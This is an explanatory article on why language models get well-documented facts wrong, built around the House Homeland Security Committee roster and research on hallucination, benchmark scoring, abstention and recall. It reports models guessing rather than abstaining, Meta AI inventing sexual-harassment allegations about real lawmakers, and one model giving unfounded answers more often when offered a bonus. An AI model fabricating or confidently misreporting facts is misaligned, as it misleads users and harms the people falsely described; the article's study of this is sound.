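# Why language models get well-documented public facts wrong, and what search changes

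## What is being asked, and where can the answer come from?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that companies have trained to hold a conversation. People use them to look up facts, many of which are public, easy to check and slow to change, such as who chairs a parliamentary committee or which judges sit on a court. Models still get some of these facts wrong. They name people who left the post a year ago or never held it, or they present an incomplete list as complete.

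Staff in the US Congress now use chatbots for drafting and research, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, and many know that the tools occasionally invent bills. One press secretary asked a chatbot for the news outlets and reporters in an unfamiliar town, then started phoning the names it gave.

### A committee roster

The US House of Representatives does much of its work in standing committees, permanent panels of members that examine bills and oversee government agencies. A committee's roster, the list of its members, is a good test of a model because official documents give the exact date of most changes and the list is long enough for an answer to be partly right.

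House rules and party rules both govern who gets a committee seat, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Rules Governing House Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures*. For instance, a member may serve on no more than two standing committees unless the House waives the limit. Each party chooses members for the committees, and the House then elects them by resolution. In the Congressional Record's *Electing Members to Certain Standing Committees of the House of Representatives*, for example, a member offers a resolution to fill one seat "by direction of the House Republican Conference", the clerk reads it, and the House agrees to it. News of a party's choice can therefore come before the official change. Late on Monday 21 July 2025, the Republicans' steering committee chose Andrew Garbarino of New York to chair the Committee on Homeland Security, as the Washington Examiner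 reported in *Andrew Garbarino selected as Homeland Security Committee chairman to succeed Mark Green*. The House elected Garbarino the next day, in *H. Res. 600* (2025).

The House publishes the result in several places. Resolutions and resignation letters appear in the Congressional Record, the official account of its proceedings. The Office of the Clerk keeps a profile of each committee and offers data on members as spreadsheet and XML files. The House's *Directory of Representatives* lists each member's assignments, and the committee has its own roster page. Any of these pages can lag behind the resolutions. Outside the government, Derek Willis's *This Congress* links each change to the resolution or letter behind it.

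House committees vary widely in size. At the start of the 119th Congress (January 2025 to January 2027), the House put 13 members on the Rules Committee and 66 on Transportation and Infrastructure. It chose Homeland Security's initial 31 members in two steps. On 6 January 2025 it elected Mark Green of Tennessee as the committee's chair, in *H. Res. 13* (2025), and Bennie Thompson of Mississippi as its senior Democrat, in *H. Res. 14* (2025). They were the only members until 14 January, when the House added 17 Republicans through *H. Res. 38* (2025) and 12 Democrats through *H. Res. 40* (2025). One of those Democrats, Pablo José Hernández of Puerto Rico, is not one of the House's 435 voting members, so a roster compiled from a list of those members would omit him.

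The membership then changed as follows.

| Date | Joined | Left | Members afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January 2025 | First full roster | | 31 |
| 5 March 2025 | | Sylvester Turner | 30 |
| 11 March 2025 | Troy Carter, Robert Garcia | | 32 |
| 20 May 2025 | Al Green | | 33 |
| 27 June 2025 | | Robert Garcia | 32 |
| 20 July 2025 | | Mark Green | 31 |
| August 2025 | | Clay Higgins | 30 |
| 18 November 2025 | Vince Fong, James Walkinshaw | | 32 |
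| 10 December 2025 | Matt Van Epps | | 33 |
| 5 January 2026 | | Marjorie Taylor Greene | 32 |
| 25 March to 21 April 2026 | Nick LaLota, David Joyce, Analilia Mejia | Tony Gonzales, Eric Swalwell | 33 |

The arrivals are simple to document because the House elected all nine by resolution: *H. Res. 214*, *H. Res. 430*, *H. Res. 886*, *H. Res. 887* and *H. Res. 940* in 2025, then *H. Res. 1135*, *H. Res. 1201* and *H. Res. 1202* in 2026. The evidence for the departures is more scattered. The Green Papers' *2026 General Election* records Turner's death. Garcia became the senior Democrat on another committee and resigned by letter, which the House entered in the Congressional Record as *Resignation as Member of Committee on Homeland Security* (2025). Higgins had lost the contest for the chair to Garbarino and gave up his seat on the committee in opposition to the new chair's agenda, but stayed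 in Congress, according to his office's *Higgins Withdraws from Homeland Security Committee* (2025). The dates for Mark Green and Marjorie Taylor Greene come from Ballotpedia's *United States House of Representatives Committee on Homeland Security*. The evidence for Gonzales and Swalwell is a Ballotpedia News report, *Analilia Mejia takes office* (2026), that their districts had no representative on 20 April 2026.

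Independent lists agree with this count. The Clerk of the House of Representatives' *Official Alphabetical List of the House of Representatives of the United States* (2025), dated 16 September, lists 30 committee members. A copy of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Members* page lists 32, including Garcia but not Al Green, so it must reflect the weeks between 11 March and 20 May 2025. LegiList's *Homeland Security Committee*, an unofficial page, lists the 33 members as of late April 2026. The 2026 index entry for the *Committee on Homeland Security (House)* in the Congressional Record runs to 20 May and shows no later appointment. It includes a March proposal to censure Andrew Ogles and remove him from the committee, but LegiList still listed him as a member after the April changes.

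Getting the number of committee members right is weak evidence that the list of names is right. The committee had 33 members in June 2025, late December 2025 and late April 2026, but the membership was different each time. Of the original 31 members, 25 were still there in late April 2026. Similar surnames can also cause mistakes. For two months in 2025, Mark Green, Al Green and Marjorie Taylor Greene all sat on the committee, and only Al Green remained by the following spring.

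All these changes came one or two at a time, but every second January the whole roster lapses. All 435 House seats were up for election on 3 November 2026. The terms of the 120th Congress begin on 3 January 2027, and the House then appoints every committee again. If it follows its 2025 timetable, the old roster will have expired a week or more before most of the new one exists. Old rosters also stay online. *Committee on Homeland Security*, an archived Clerk's page from the 117th Congress of 2021–2022, shows Thompson as chair and a Democratic majority of 19 to 16, and its title does not identify it as an old page.

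### How a model comes to state a fact

Developers build a language model in two stages. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats them as separate sources of error. In the first stage, pretraining, a program feeds the model an enormous body of text and has it predict each next fragment from the ones before. After each batch of predictions, the program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the fragments that actually came next slightly more probable. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but hasn't been trained as an assistant. In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, partly by training it on graded answers. They often also aim to reduce false statements.

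A language model learns who sits on a committee from its training text, not from a table that someone enters. If many pages mention Clay Higgins alongside the Homeland Security Committee, training shifts the model's weights so that a mention of one makes the other more probable, and the model can later complete a sentence about Higgins correctly. Researchers call what a model can state from its weights alone its parametric memory ("parameters" is another word for weights). This memory is uneven because reporters write often about a committee's chair, while a junior member's seat may appear only in a press release and a few lists.

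Parametric memory also stops at the training cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. A model with a cutoff in June 2025 has learned from text that names Mark Green as the chair and none that names Garbarino as chair. Companies release a model some time after its cutoff, and people keep using it long after that, but its weights don't change. Coverage of events just before the cutoff can also be thin. With a cutoff in August 2025, the training text might include a few weeks of reports on Garbarino as chair, against more than two years of reports on Green, who had held the post since 2023. No model with a cutoff before January 2027, however capable, can have the roster of the 120th Congress in its weights.

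The answer can also come from retrieved text. Software connected to the model runs a web search or queries a database, then adds the text it finds to the model's input alongside the question. The model composes its answer from that text. If the text includes the Clerk's current list, the model does not need to have learned who sits on the committee, and its cutoff matters much less. The answer now depends on which page the search returned, which could be the archived roster of the 117th Congress. A chatbot with a search tool may also answer without using it, and someone who sees only the answer often cannot tell whether it came from retrieved text.

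### What the model has and what it does

What a model has in its weights is different from what it does when someone asks a question. People tend to confuse the two when they ask whether a wrong answer from memory came from missing data or hallucination. Suppose someone asks a model without search in spring 2026 who chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security. The right answer is Garbarino.

| What the model has | How that can come about | What the model may do |
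|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The training text hardly touches the committee | Abstain, or make up a name |
| Only the old fact | The cutoff falls before July 2025 | Answer "Mark Green", or abstain because the post may have changed hands |
| Both the old fact and the new one | The training text covers both chairs | Answer "Garbarino" or "Mark Green" |
| The new fact, out of reach | The model can complete a familiar sentence with Garbarino's name but does not produce it in reply to the plain question | Abstain, or give some wrong name |

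Abstaining means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. The last row is a recall failure, in which training has encoded the fact in the weights but the model does not retrieve it when asked the question. In every row the model can respond in more than one way, and even in the first it can guess the right name by luck. A wrong answer alone is therefore poor evidence of what information the model had.

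The difference is clearer in a hypothetical example where someone asks for the committee's full roster in late April 2026. The model has a training cutoff of February 2025 and no search tool. It lists all 31 members as of January 2025 and adds a thirty-second, Representative Thomas Hale of Ohio, who does not exist.

Of the 32 names, 25 match the official record. Six are former members, including Turner, who had died more than a year earlier, and one, Hale, was never a member. The list also omits eight sitting members because they joined after the cutoff. These omissions make the answer false if it begins "the members are", but only incomplete if it begins "members include".

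Missing data explains much of this. The model had no text about any change after February 2025, which is why Mejia is absent and Higgins is present. It does not explain Hale, since the model needed no newer information to leave Hale out. The model could truthfully have given its 31 names as the roster of early 2025 and added that the list had probably changed. Fabrication is one response to missing data, and abstaining or giving a dated answer are others. Kalai and colleagues trace the habit of guessing to training and grading that reward it. The answer to "missing data or hallucination?" is therefore that this roster shows both.

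Definitions of hallucination differ on whether they cover the six outdated names. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and count any output that contains at least one. The invented roster therefore qualifies even without Hale. The same paper mentions a common alternative, which defines a hallucination as output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Hale counts under that definition but Higgins does not, because the training text did place Higgins on the committee.

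Kalai and colleagues say their mathematical result covers both definitions because they assume the training data contains only valid statements, so a factual error cannot be grounded in it. This assumption works for a birthday but less well for a roster, because a correct sentence about who holds a position can become false over time. "Mark Green chairs the committee" was true when reporters wrote it in March 2025 and false by August. The two definitions can classify a claim like this differently, so a hallucination rate means little without knowing which definition was used.

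Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy*, applies the word broadly, to any inaccurate output that appears plausible. Shao also distinguishes cases where no reliable human knowledge exists, as with unsettled science, from cases where credible knowledge exists but the model has no access to it. A committee roster always falls in the second group because the House has the answer, which makes a wrong roster easier to diagnose than a wrong answer about an open scientific question.

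The broad sense of hallucination, a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact, is more useful for counting errors but too coarse for fixing them, because it covers both fabrications and outdated answers. A fabrication is an answer that was never true, such as Hale, or a real representative who never served on the committee. An outdated answer used to be true, such as Higgins after August 2025. More recent training text or a good search result would probably remove Higgins from the list, but there is less reason to expect either to remove Hale.

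## Why does a model invent an answer instead of saying it does not know?

In April 2024, reporters at City & State, which covers New York politics, received a screenshot of a conversation with Meta AI, the chatbot in Facebook Messenger. Someone had typed a state lawmaker's name and "sexual harassment", and the chatbot had described an incident that never happened. The reporters then tried the names of more than a dozen lawmakers from both parties, according to City & State's *Meta AI falsely claims lawmakers were accused of sexual harassment*. For most of them, Meta AI invented similar allegations, along with investigations and punishments, particularly the loss of committee assignments. It claimed that one lawmaker had resigned in a year when that person held no office, and another of its stories featured a state senator who does not exist.

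This case is dated. Meta AI was about seven months old, Meta was already updating it, and the free version of ChatGPT made up no such stories when the reporters gave it similar prompts. The case is still useful because it shows that Meta AI could abstain, though not reliably. It invented nothing about Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez or Chuck Schumer, two New York politicians with national profiles. When reporters asked outright whether a lawmaker had faced accusations, it often replied, correctly, that it could find no such information. Those replies linked to sources and the invented stories never did, so a web search may explain some of the difference. But in two responses, Meta AI reported finding no credible evidence and then described false allegations anyway.

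Kalai and colleagues attribute invented answers to both pretraining and post-training. Pretraining produces false statements even when every statement in the training text is true. Post-training then leaves many of these errors uncorrected, because most tests of language models score a lucky guess higher than an admission of ignorance.

### How true text can produce false statements

The first part of the argument starts with judging whether a given statement is true, which is easier than writing. Kalai and colleagues call this the Is-It-Valid problem. Every plausible statement on a subject is either valid or an error. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, has to label each statement in a test as one or the other. Half the test statements are valid ones from the training text, and half are errors picked at random.

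Any base model can serve as this classifier, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Suppose there are 1,000 possible errors. The rule is then to label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 in 1,000, and to label it an error otherwise. The misclassification rate is the share of labels that are wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that this rate limits how truthful the model can be when it writes:

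error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − miscalibration

If the classifier mislabels 10% of the test, the model's rate of generating errors must be at least 20% minus the two small terms.

The proof considers the two mistakes a classifier can make. If it accepts a false statement, the model must give that statement more than a 1-in-1,000 chance, so the model will write it more than once in every 1,000 attempts. If it rejects a true statement, the training text contains a statement to which the model gives a low probability. A well-calibrated model produces such low-probability statements about as often as the text does, but it does not separate the true ones from the false ones. Since errors far outnumber valid statements, nearly everything it writes from that group is false. The factor of two comes from the test's half-and-half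 design.

The two subtracted terms, the ratio of valid statements to errors and the miscalibration, are usually small. A person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is tiny. Miscalibration here is the gap between how much probability the model puts on the statements it rates as likely and how often those statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to close this gap, because as long as it remains, scaling those probabilities up or down would make the model better at predicting text. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The base model's confidence matched its accuracy well, and the match got worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers.

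All of this can happen even if the training text contains no false sentences. Real training text contains many, and base models can repeat them, so Kalai and colleagues expect actual error rates to be higher than their bound.

Under the bound, the error rate depends on how hard it is to tell true statements from false ones, which varies by subject. Spelling follows regular patterns that occur everywhere, so models rarely misspell words. Counting letters is also regular, but some models are badly suited to it. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and got 1. Reasoning helped because the question contained the answer. A model can't work out who joined a committee last month if it has never come across the name.

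### Facts with no pattern

Committee appointments are more like birthdays than spelling. Knowing other people's birthdays does not help anyone work out Adam Kalai's. When Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama also gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, none of them correct.

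For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's error rate will be at least about the singleton rate. A singleton is a question that the training text answers exactly once, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of all birthday facts wrong.

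Facts that appear only once in the training text matter, even though a model could have memorized them, because they indicate how many facts the model has never seen. Alan Turing found that the share of one-off observations in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be something new. If a fifth of the statements in a large sample of text each concern a committee mentioned nowhere else in it, then about a fifth of further statements would concern committees missing from the sample, and a model trained on that sample would have no information about them.

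A hypothetical example shows how strong the guarantee is. Suppose the training text includes 10 million statements about who chairs which committee, covering every parliament and town council in the world. For 2 million of them, no other statement in the text names that committee's chair. The singleton rate is 20%. Suppose also that each body has 101 members, which leaves 100 wrong answers per question. The full theorem subtracts three amounts from the 20%:

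- 2 points, because the number of wrong answers is limited (2 ÷ 100);
- about 4 points for chance variation in the sample, from the formula (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N, where N is the number of statements;
- whatever miscalibration remains.

The model must then name a wrong chair at least 14% of the time, minus any miscalibration. This holds with at least 99% probability under the theorem's assumptions. With only 100,000 statements, the allowance for chance grows to 33 percentage points and the theorem no longer sets a minimum error rate. The theorem therefore applies to large families of facts and cannot predict how a model will do on one roster of 33 people. The error rate also gives more weight to questions that come up more often in text, so a famous committee counts for more than an obscure one.

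Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound is nearly as tight as possible by describing a perfectly calibrated procedure whose error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate.

Real committee assignments follow some patterns, unlike the random answers in the theorem. The majority party holds the chair, so a model can predict the chair's party from which party controls the House. Members usually keep their seats within a Congress, so a model that repeated an old Homeland Security roster would get most of it right. The limit of two standing committees per member rules out some combinations.

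Who fills a vacancy, and when, is much closer to arbitrary. Party control and existing assignments narrow the field, but a model could not infer from earlier appointments that the House would add Vince Fong and James Walkinshaw on 18 November 2025. A partial pattern can also make errors harder to notice, because it steers the model towards wrong names that look right. Thomas Hale of Ohio, the invented member in the earlier example, looks plausible because the name is ordinary and the state is real.

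A fact can be officially documented and still be rare in training text. The House resolution that put Al Green on the committee in May 2025 officially records his appointment, but it is one short document among an enormous number. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and it gives a passage no extra weight because a legislature issued it. Learning a fact depends on how often it recurs, and the press has little reason to repeat a routine appointment. This may be part of why Meta AI made up stories about state legislators but not about Schumer, although City & State's test cannot separate the effect of the amount of text about a person from other causes.

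### Why the theorem does not make invention inevitable

The theorem applies only to base models, and post-training can move a model away from the calibration that the proof relies on.

The theorem also counts "I don't know" as a valid response, so a base model that always gave it would make no errors. But that model would imitate its training text poorly, because people who write about a committee's chair generally name one. A base model learns to abstain about as often as its sources do, and reporters seldom write that they don't know who chairs a committee.

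Hallucination can be eliminated in principle, although several writers have argued otherwise. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by connecting a database of answers to a calculator and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be useless for most of what people ask. The same paper cites theoretical work by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that does more than repeat its training text must either produce some invalid statements or never produce some valid ones. Developers can therefore reduce errors by accepting narrower coverage, and the practical dispute is about how much coverage to give up.

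Miao and Kearns tested the link between singletons and errors in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They trained small models on artificial data, controlling the share of facts that appeared only once, and found that hallucination rose with that share. When they deliberately repeated a small part of the training data, the models became less calibrated and hallucinated less. Both results agree with the theorem, but they come from much simpler systems than a commercial chatbot and do not establish how much of a chatbot's error rate is due to singletons.

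### What grading rewards

Models also invent answers because most tests reward guessing. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a scoring rule, and try to raise their models' scores. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a 30% chance of naming the right committee chair, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing would still score higher on average if the chance were only 1%.

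Kalai and colleagues compare a model that invents an answer to a student who bluffs in an exam. They imagine one model that always signals its uncertainty correctly and a second that is identical except that it guesses whenever it is unsure. The second model makes more false statements but gets a higher score.

If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the same guess has an expected score of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so abstaining is better. In general, if a model should answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t, the right penalty for a wrong answer is t ÷ (1 − t).

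| Answer only if confidence is above | Points lost for an error | Expected score of a guess with a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 |

(The first version of the paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

The same reasoning applies to a list. If a grader gives a point for every correct committee member and deducts nothing for wrong names, adding a doubtful name can only help. A model trained with that grader would learn to give long lists.

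Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine scored answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up details. They propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question itself, in the benchmarks that developers already care about. They argue that adding another specialized hallucination test would not help much if all the prominent tests continue to reward guessing.

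This argument shows that guessing is the best strategy under common scoring rules, but not how much developers train towards those rules, or how often models would make things up if the benchmarks changed. In post-training, developers also train models directly to avoid false statements, with some success. Ordinary benchmarks probably work against that effort, but to an unknown extent.

### A benchmark that penalizes wrong answers

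In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that addresses this complaint. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities, each with a short, exact answer such as a name, date or number. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. Models answer from what they learned in training, without tools, and are told to answer only if they are confident because abstaining is better than being wrong.

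A second model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Responses graded partly correct or not attempted count as zero. This is equivalent to a penalty of 1 point in the table above, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% sure.

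The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. It measures how often a model gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one, rather than the share of all answers that were wrong.

When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* (2025), only three of 36 models scored above zero on its index: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. The launch announcement gives Claude 4.1 Opus a hallucination rate of 48%. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly, but its hallucination rate of 81% put its score below zero.

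Scores have risen a great deal since then, mostly because models have become more accurate. When Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed its lead mainly to higher accuracy. In September, its successor, Fable 5.1, reached the highest accuracy yet, 67.2% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But it also guessed more, with a hallucination rate of 72.6% against 63.6% for Fable 5, and the two changes cancelled out in the index.

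The newest results use a different set of 3,000 questions, version 1.1, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected others and added new ones. It warns that scores are not directly comparable with those from the first version. Its current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, first, with 79% accuracy and a net score (formerly called the index) of 67.

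If 79% of answers were correct and the index is 67, then 12% were incorrect. The remaining 9% were abstentions or partly correct answers. The hallucination rate is therefore 12 ÷ 21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be from about 51% to 63%.

The table applies the same arithmetic to earlier models. For each model, the accuracy and either the index or the hallucination rate are published, and the other columns are calculated from those two figures.

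| Model | Version | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |

Fable 5.2 answers about one in eight questions wrong, on a set chosen to be hard. That is far better than any model did at launch. The new questions don't explain the improvement, since most models score lower on them. But when Fable 5.2 doesn't have the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more often than it abstains, despite being instructed to abstain. Some of the answers may come from a different version of Claude, because Anthropic's system redirects requests that trigger its safety filters.

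A low hallucination rate does not make a model reliable either. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low rate at launch because it declined so many questions, and it still gave more wrong answers than right ones. On the current page, two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%, and neither Gemini version is among the three most accurate entries. The rate can also go up when a model improves, a flaw the index does not have. If Fable 5.2 had answered the remaining 9% of questions correctly, without changing any other answer, its hallucination rate would have risen from 57% to 100%, because all its remaining failures would be wrong answers.

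AA-Omniscience is indirect evidence about how models answer questions on officeholders, because it was not designed to test facts that change. Fewer than 2% of the original questions depended on information first published in 2025. The results mostly reflect gaps in models' memory and their tendency to guess, rather than outdated answers.

Artificial Analysis has since added the benchmark to its overall ranking of models, where accuracy counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. This is close to the mainstream score that Kalai and colleagues asked for, one that penalizes wrong answers.

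### When a name looks familiar

Incentives explain why a model might learn to guess in general, but not why it abstains on one question and makes up an answer to the next. Research into the internal workings of models suggests that one influence is whether the name in the question is familiar.

In March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers identified features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others. They found that one group of features is active by default and leads the model to decline questions. When a question contains a well-known name, other features respond to the name and suppress the refusal.

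For example, the model correctly named basketball as Michael Jordan's sport but declined to name one for "Michael Batkin", a name the researchers had made up. When they switched on the features for known names during the question about Batkin, the model answered that he played chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the model's internal activity and the answer changed with it.

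The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. According to the researchers, the model recognized his name, which suppressed the refusal, but lacked the specific fact. Questions about committees could easily produce this combination, because training data may include a great deal about a member of Congress and almost nothing about that member's committee seats. It is less certain that newer models work the same way, since the study covered one small model that is now old.

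Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, used the answers of three recent models to test name recognition. They took 995 people with widely read Wikipedia pages and created up to four similar or unrelated names for each. One kind, the near miss, differs from the real name by a single edit. They asked each model whether it knew of a specific person with exactly the name given, and told it not to guess.

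| Model | Recognized the real figure | Claimed to know an unrelated invented name | Linked a near miss to the real figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93% | 5% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 20% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99% | 15% | 79% |

The last column is not an error rate, because the question invited models to name any known person whose name closely resembled the one given. A model that gave such a name was following instructions. The middle column is better evidence of false familiarity, though its figures may also be too high. Wang and Song excluded the names of notable people, but an invented name could still match a real person who is less well known.

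Another experiment tested whether familiarity leads a model to supply facts that it should leave out. The models read short texts about a person and had to record that person's occupation, using only what the text stated or clearly implied. Some texts gave no clue, for example by mentioning only that someone had joined a choir, so the right answer was "cannot determine". Claude and Gemini always gave that answer. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's occupation in 17% of cases when the text used the famous name, in about 1% when the name was slightly different, and never when it was an unrelated invention. The rate was highest, at 31%, for people who had been in the public eye continuously, and was 7% for those who had attracted attention for a single month. Changing one letter of the name usually prevented the error, so at least in this task the model was reacting to a particular person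 and not to a vaguely familiar name.

Unlike the fabrications about New York lawmakers, nearly all of these answers were true of the famous person, but the model still had no basis for giving them. When Wang and Song promised a bonus for every specific answer, GPT-5.6 Luna's rate rose from 17% to 29%. A warning that inaccurate annotators would lose their place on the project also raised the rate, to 26%, although the only accurate response was to abstain. Neither instruction had any real effect on Claude or Gemini. A reminder that the person might merely share a name with someone famous cut GPT-5.6 Luna's rate to zero.

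## Why can a model get a committee roster wrong when it has stored the facts?

When a model leaves out a committee member or names the wrong one, the cause may be a failure to recall the fact rather than a gap in the training data. More training text can fill a gap, but it may do little to help the model recall a fact it has already stored.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) devised a way to distinguish facts a model never stored (empty shelves) from stored facts it cannot reach (lost keys). For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

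### How to test whether a model has stored a fact

Outside researchers cannot inspect the weights of GPT-5 or Gemini 3, so Calderon and colleagues define storage by what a model can do. They count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a setting like the text it learned from, which means passing either of two tests. In the first, the model must continue a passage from a Wikipedia article, typically about 100 words, that stops just before the answer. In the second, it must answer a question that replaces the passage's last sentence.

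Knowing a fact is a stricter standard. The model has to pass four questions without seeing the passage. Two are wordings of a direct question, which gives the name that comes first in the source text and asks for the later one. The other two are wordings of a reverse question, which gives the later name and asks for the earlier one. The model answers each question eight times and passes it if more than half of the gradable answers are correct.

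Suppose an article says that Andrew Garbarino chairs the Committee on Homeland Security. A model continues the shortened article correctly six times out of eight, so it encodes the fact. When asked what Garbarino chairs, it always names the right committee, but it names him only three times out of eight when asked who chairs that committee. By this definition, the model does not know the fact.

The researchers asked the four questions with and without thinking, the text a model writes to work through a question before answering. They did not allow thinking in the encoding tests, because a model might then infer an answer it had not stored. They used the results to sort facts into five profiles.

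| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

The resulting benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions each: the two encoding tests, the four knowledge questions and multiple-choice versions of those four. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the facts and wrote the questions, using web searches to check them. The researchers reviewed the facts by hand and discarded fewer than 2%. They tested 13 models and graded more than 4 million answers.

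### Stored facts that models fail to produce

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them, and even with thinking they failed on 11–12%. Most of these models' failures on this benchmark therefore involved facts they had stored.

Smaller models store far fewer facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to 23% in the largest (27 billion). Recall failures grew over the same range, peaking at 33% with thinking, because the models could not produce many of the newly stored facts when asked.

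Obscure facts were only slightly less likely than popular ones to be stored in the weights, but they were much harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Among the facts it encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. A junior member's committee seat is closer to the obscure facts.

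The definitions widen the gap between encoding and knowing, because a model encodes a fact if it passes either of two tests but knows it only if it passes all four questions. A model with an independent 93% chance of passing each question would fail at least one of the four for about a quarter of the facts. Some gap would remain under a looser standard, since GPT-5 passed the direct questions, which follow the order of the text, for only 82.9% of the facts it encoded.

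These figures do not apply to officeholders, because the researchers excluded facts that can change and questions with more than one answer. The holder of a committee seat can change, and a question about a full roster also has more than one answer. The 95% figure for GPT-5 therefore does not measure how many of the House's current committee assignments it has stored. When a post has a new holder, the old and new names may also interfere with each other in a model's recall.

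### Asking in the other direction

A biography or press release usually names the member before the committee, as in "Pablo José Hernández serves on the Committee on Homeland Security". A model can do well on "Which committees is Hernández on?", which follows that order, and badly on "Who is on the Committee on Homeland Security?", which reverses it and asks for 33 names instead of one or two. Researchers call this pattern the reversal curse.

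Twelve of the 13 models that Calderon and colleagues tested did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5 passed the reverse questions for 74% of the facts it encoded, about nine points lower than for direct questions. When the questions were multiple-choice, however, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. The researchers conclude that the models had stored the link in both directions and could recognize the answer, but could not produce it unprompted. The evidence for this is good but not conclusive, because the models could still have answered by elimination, although the three wrong options made that harder by matching the right one in type and theme.

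Some texts, such as House resolutions and roster pages, do name the committee first and then its members. For a model trained on many such lists, a question about a committee's roster follows the same order as the training text. Whether the model answers correctly may therefore depend on how many of these lists it was trained on, and on their dates.

*GPTKB v1.5* (2025) found the same imbalance in a far larger experiment. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for every fact it could produce about the American engineer Vannevar Bush. They then asked about every person, place and thing named in the answer, and repeated this through ten layers. After 18 days and $14,136 in fees, they had 100 million short statements about 6.1 million subjects.

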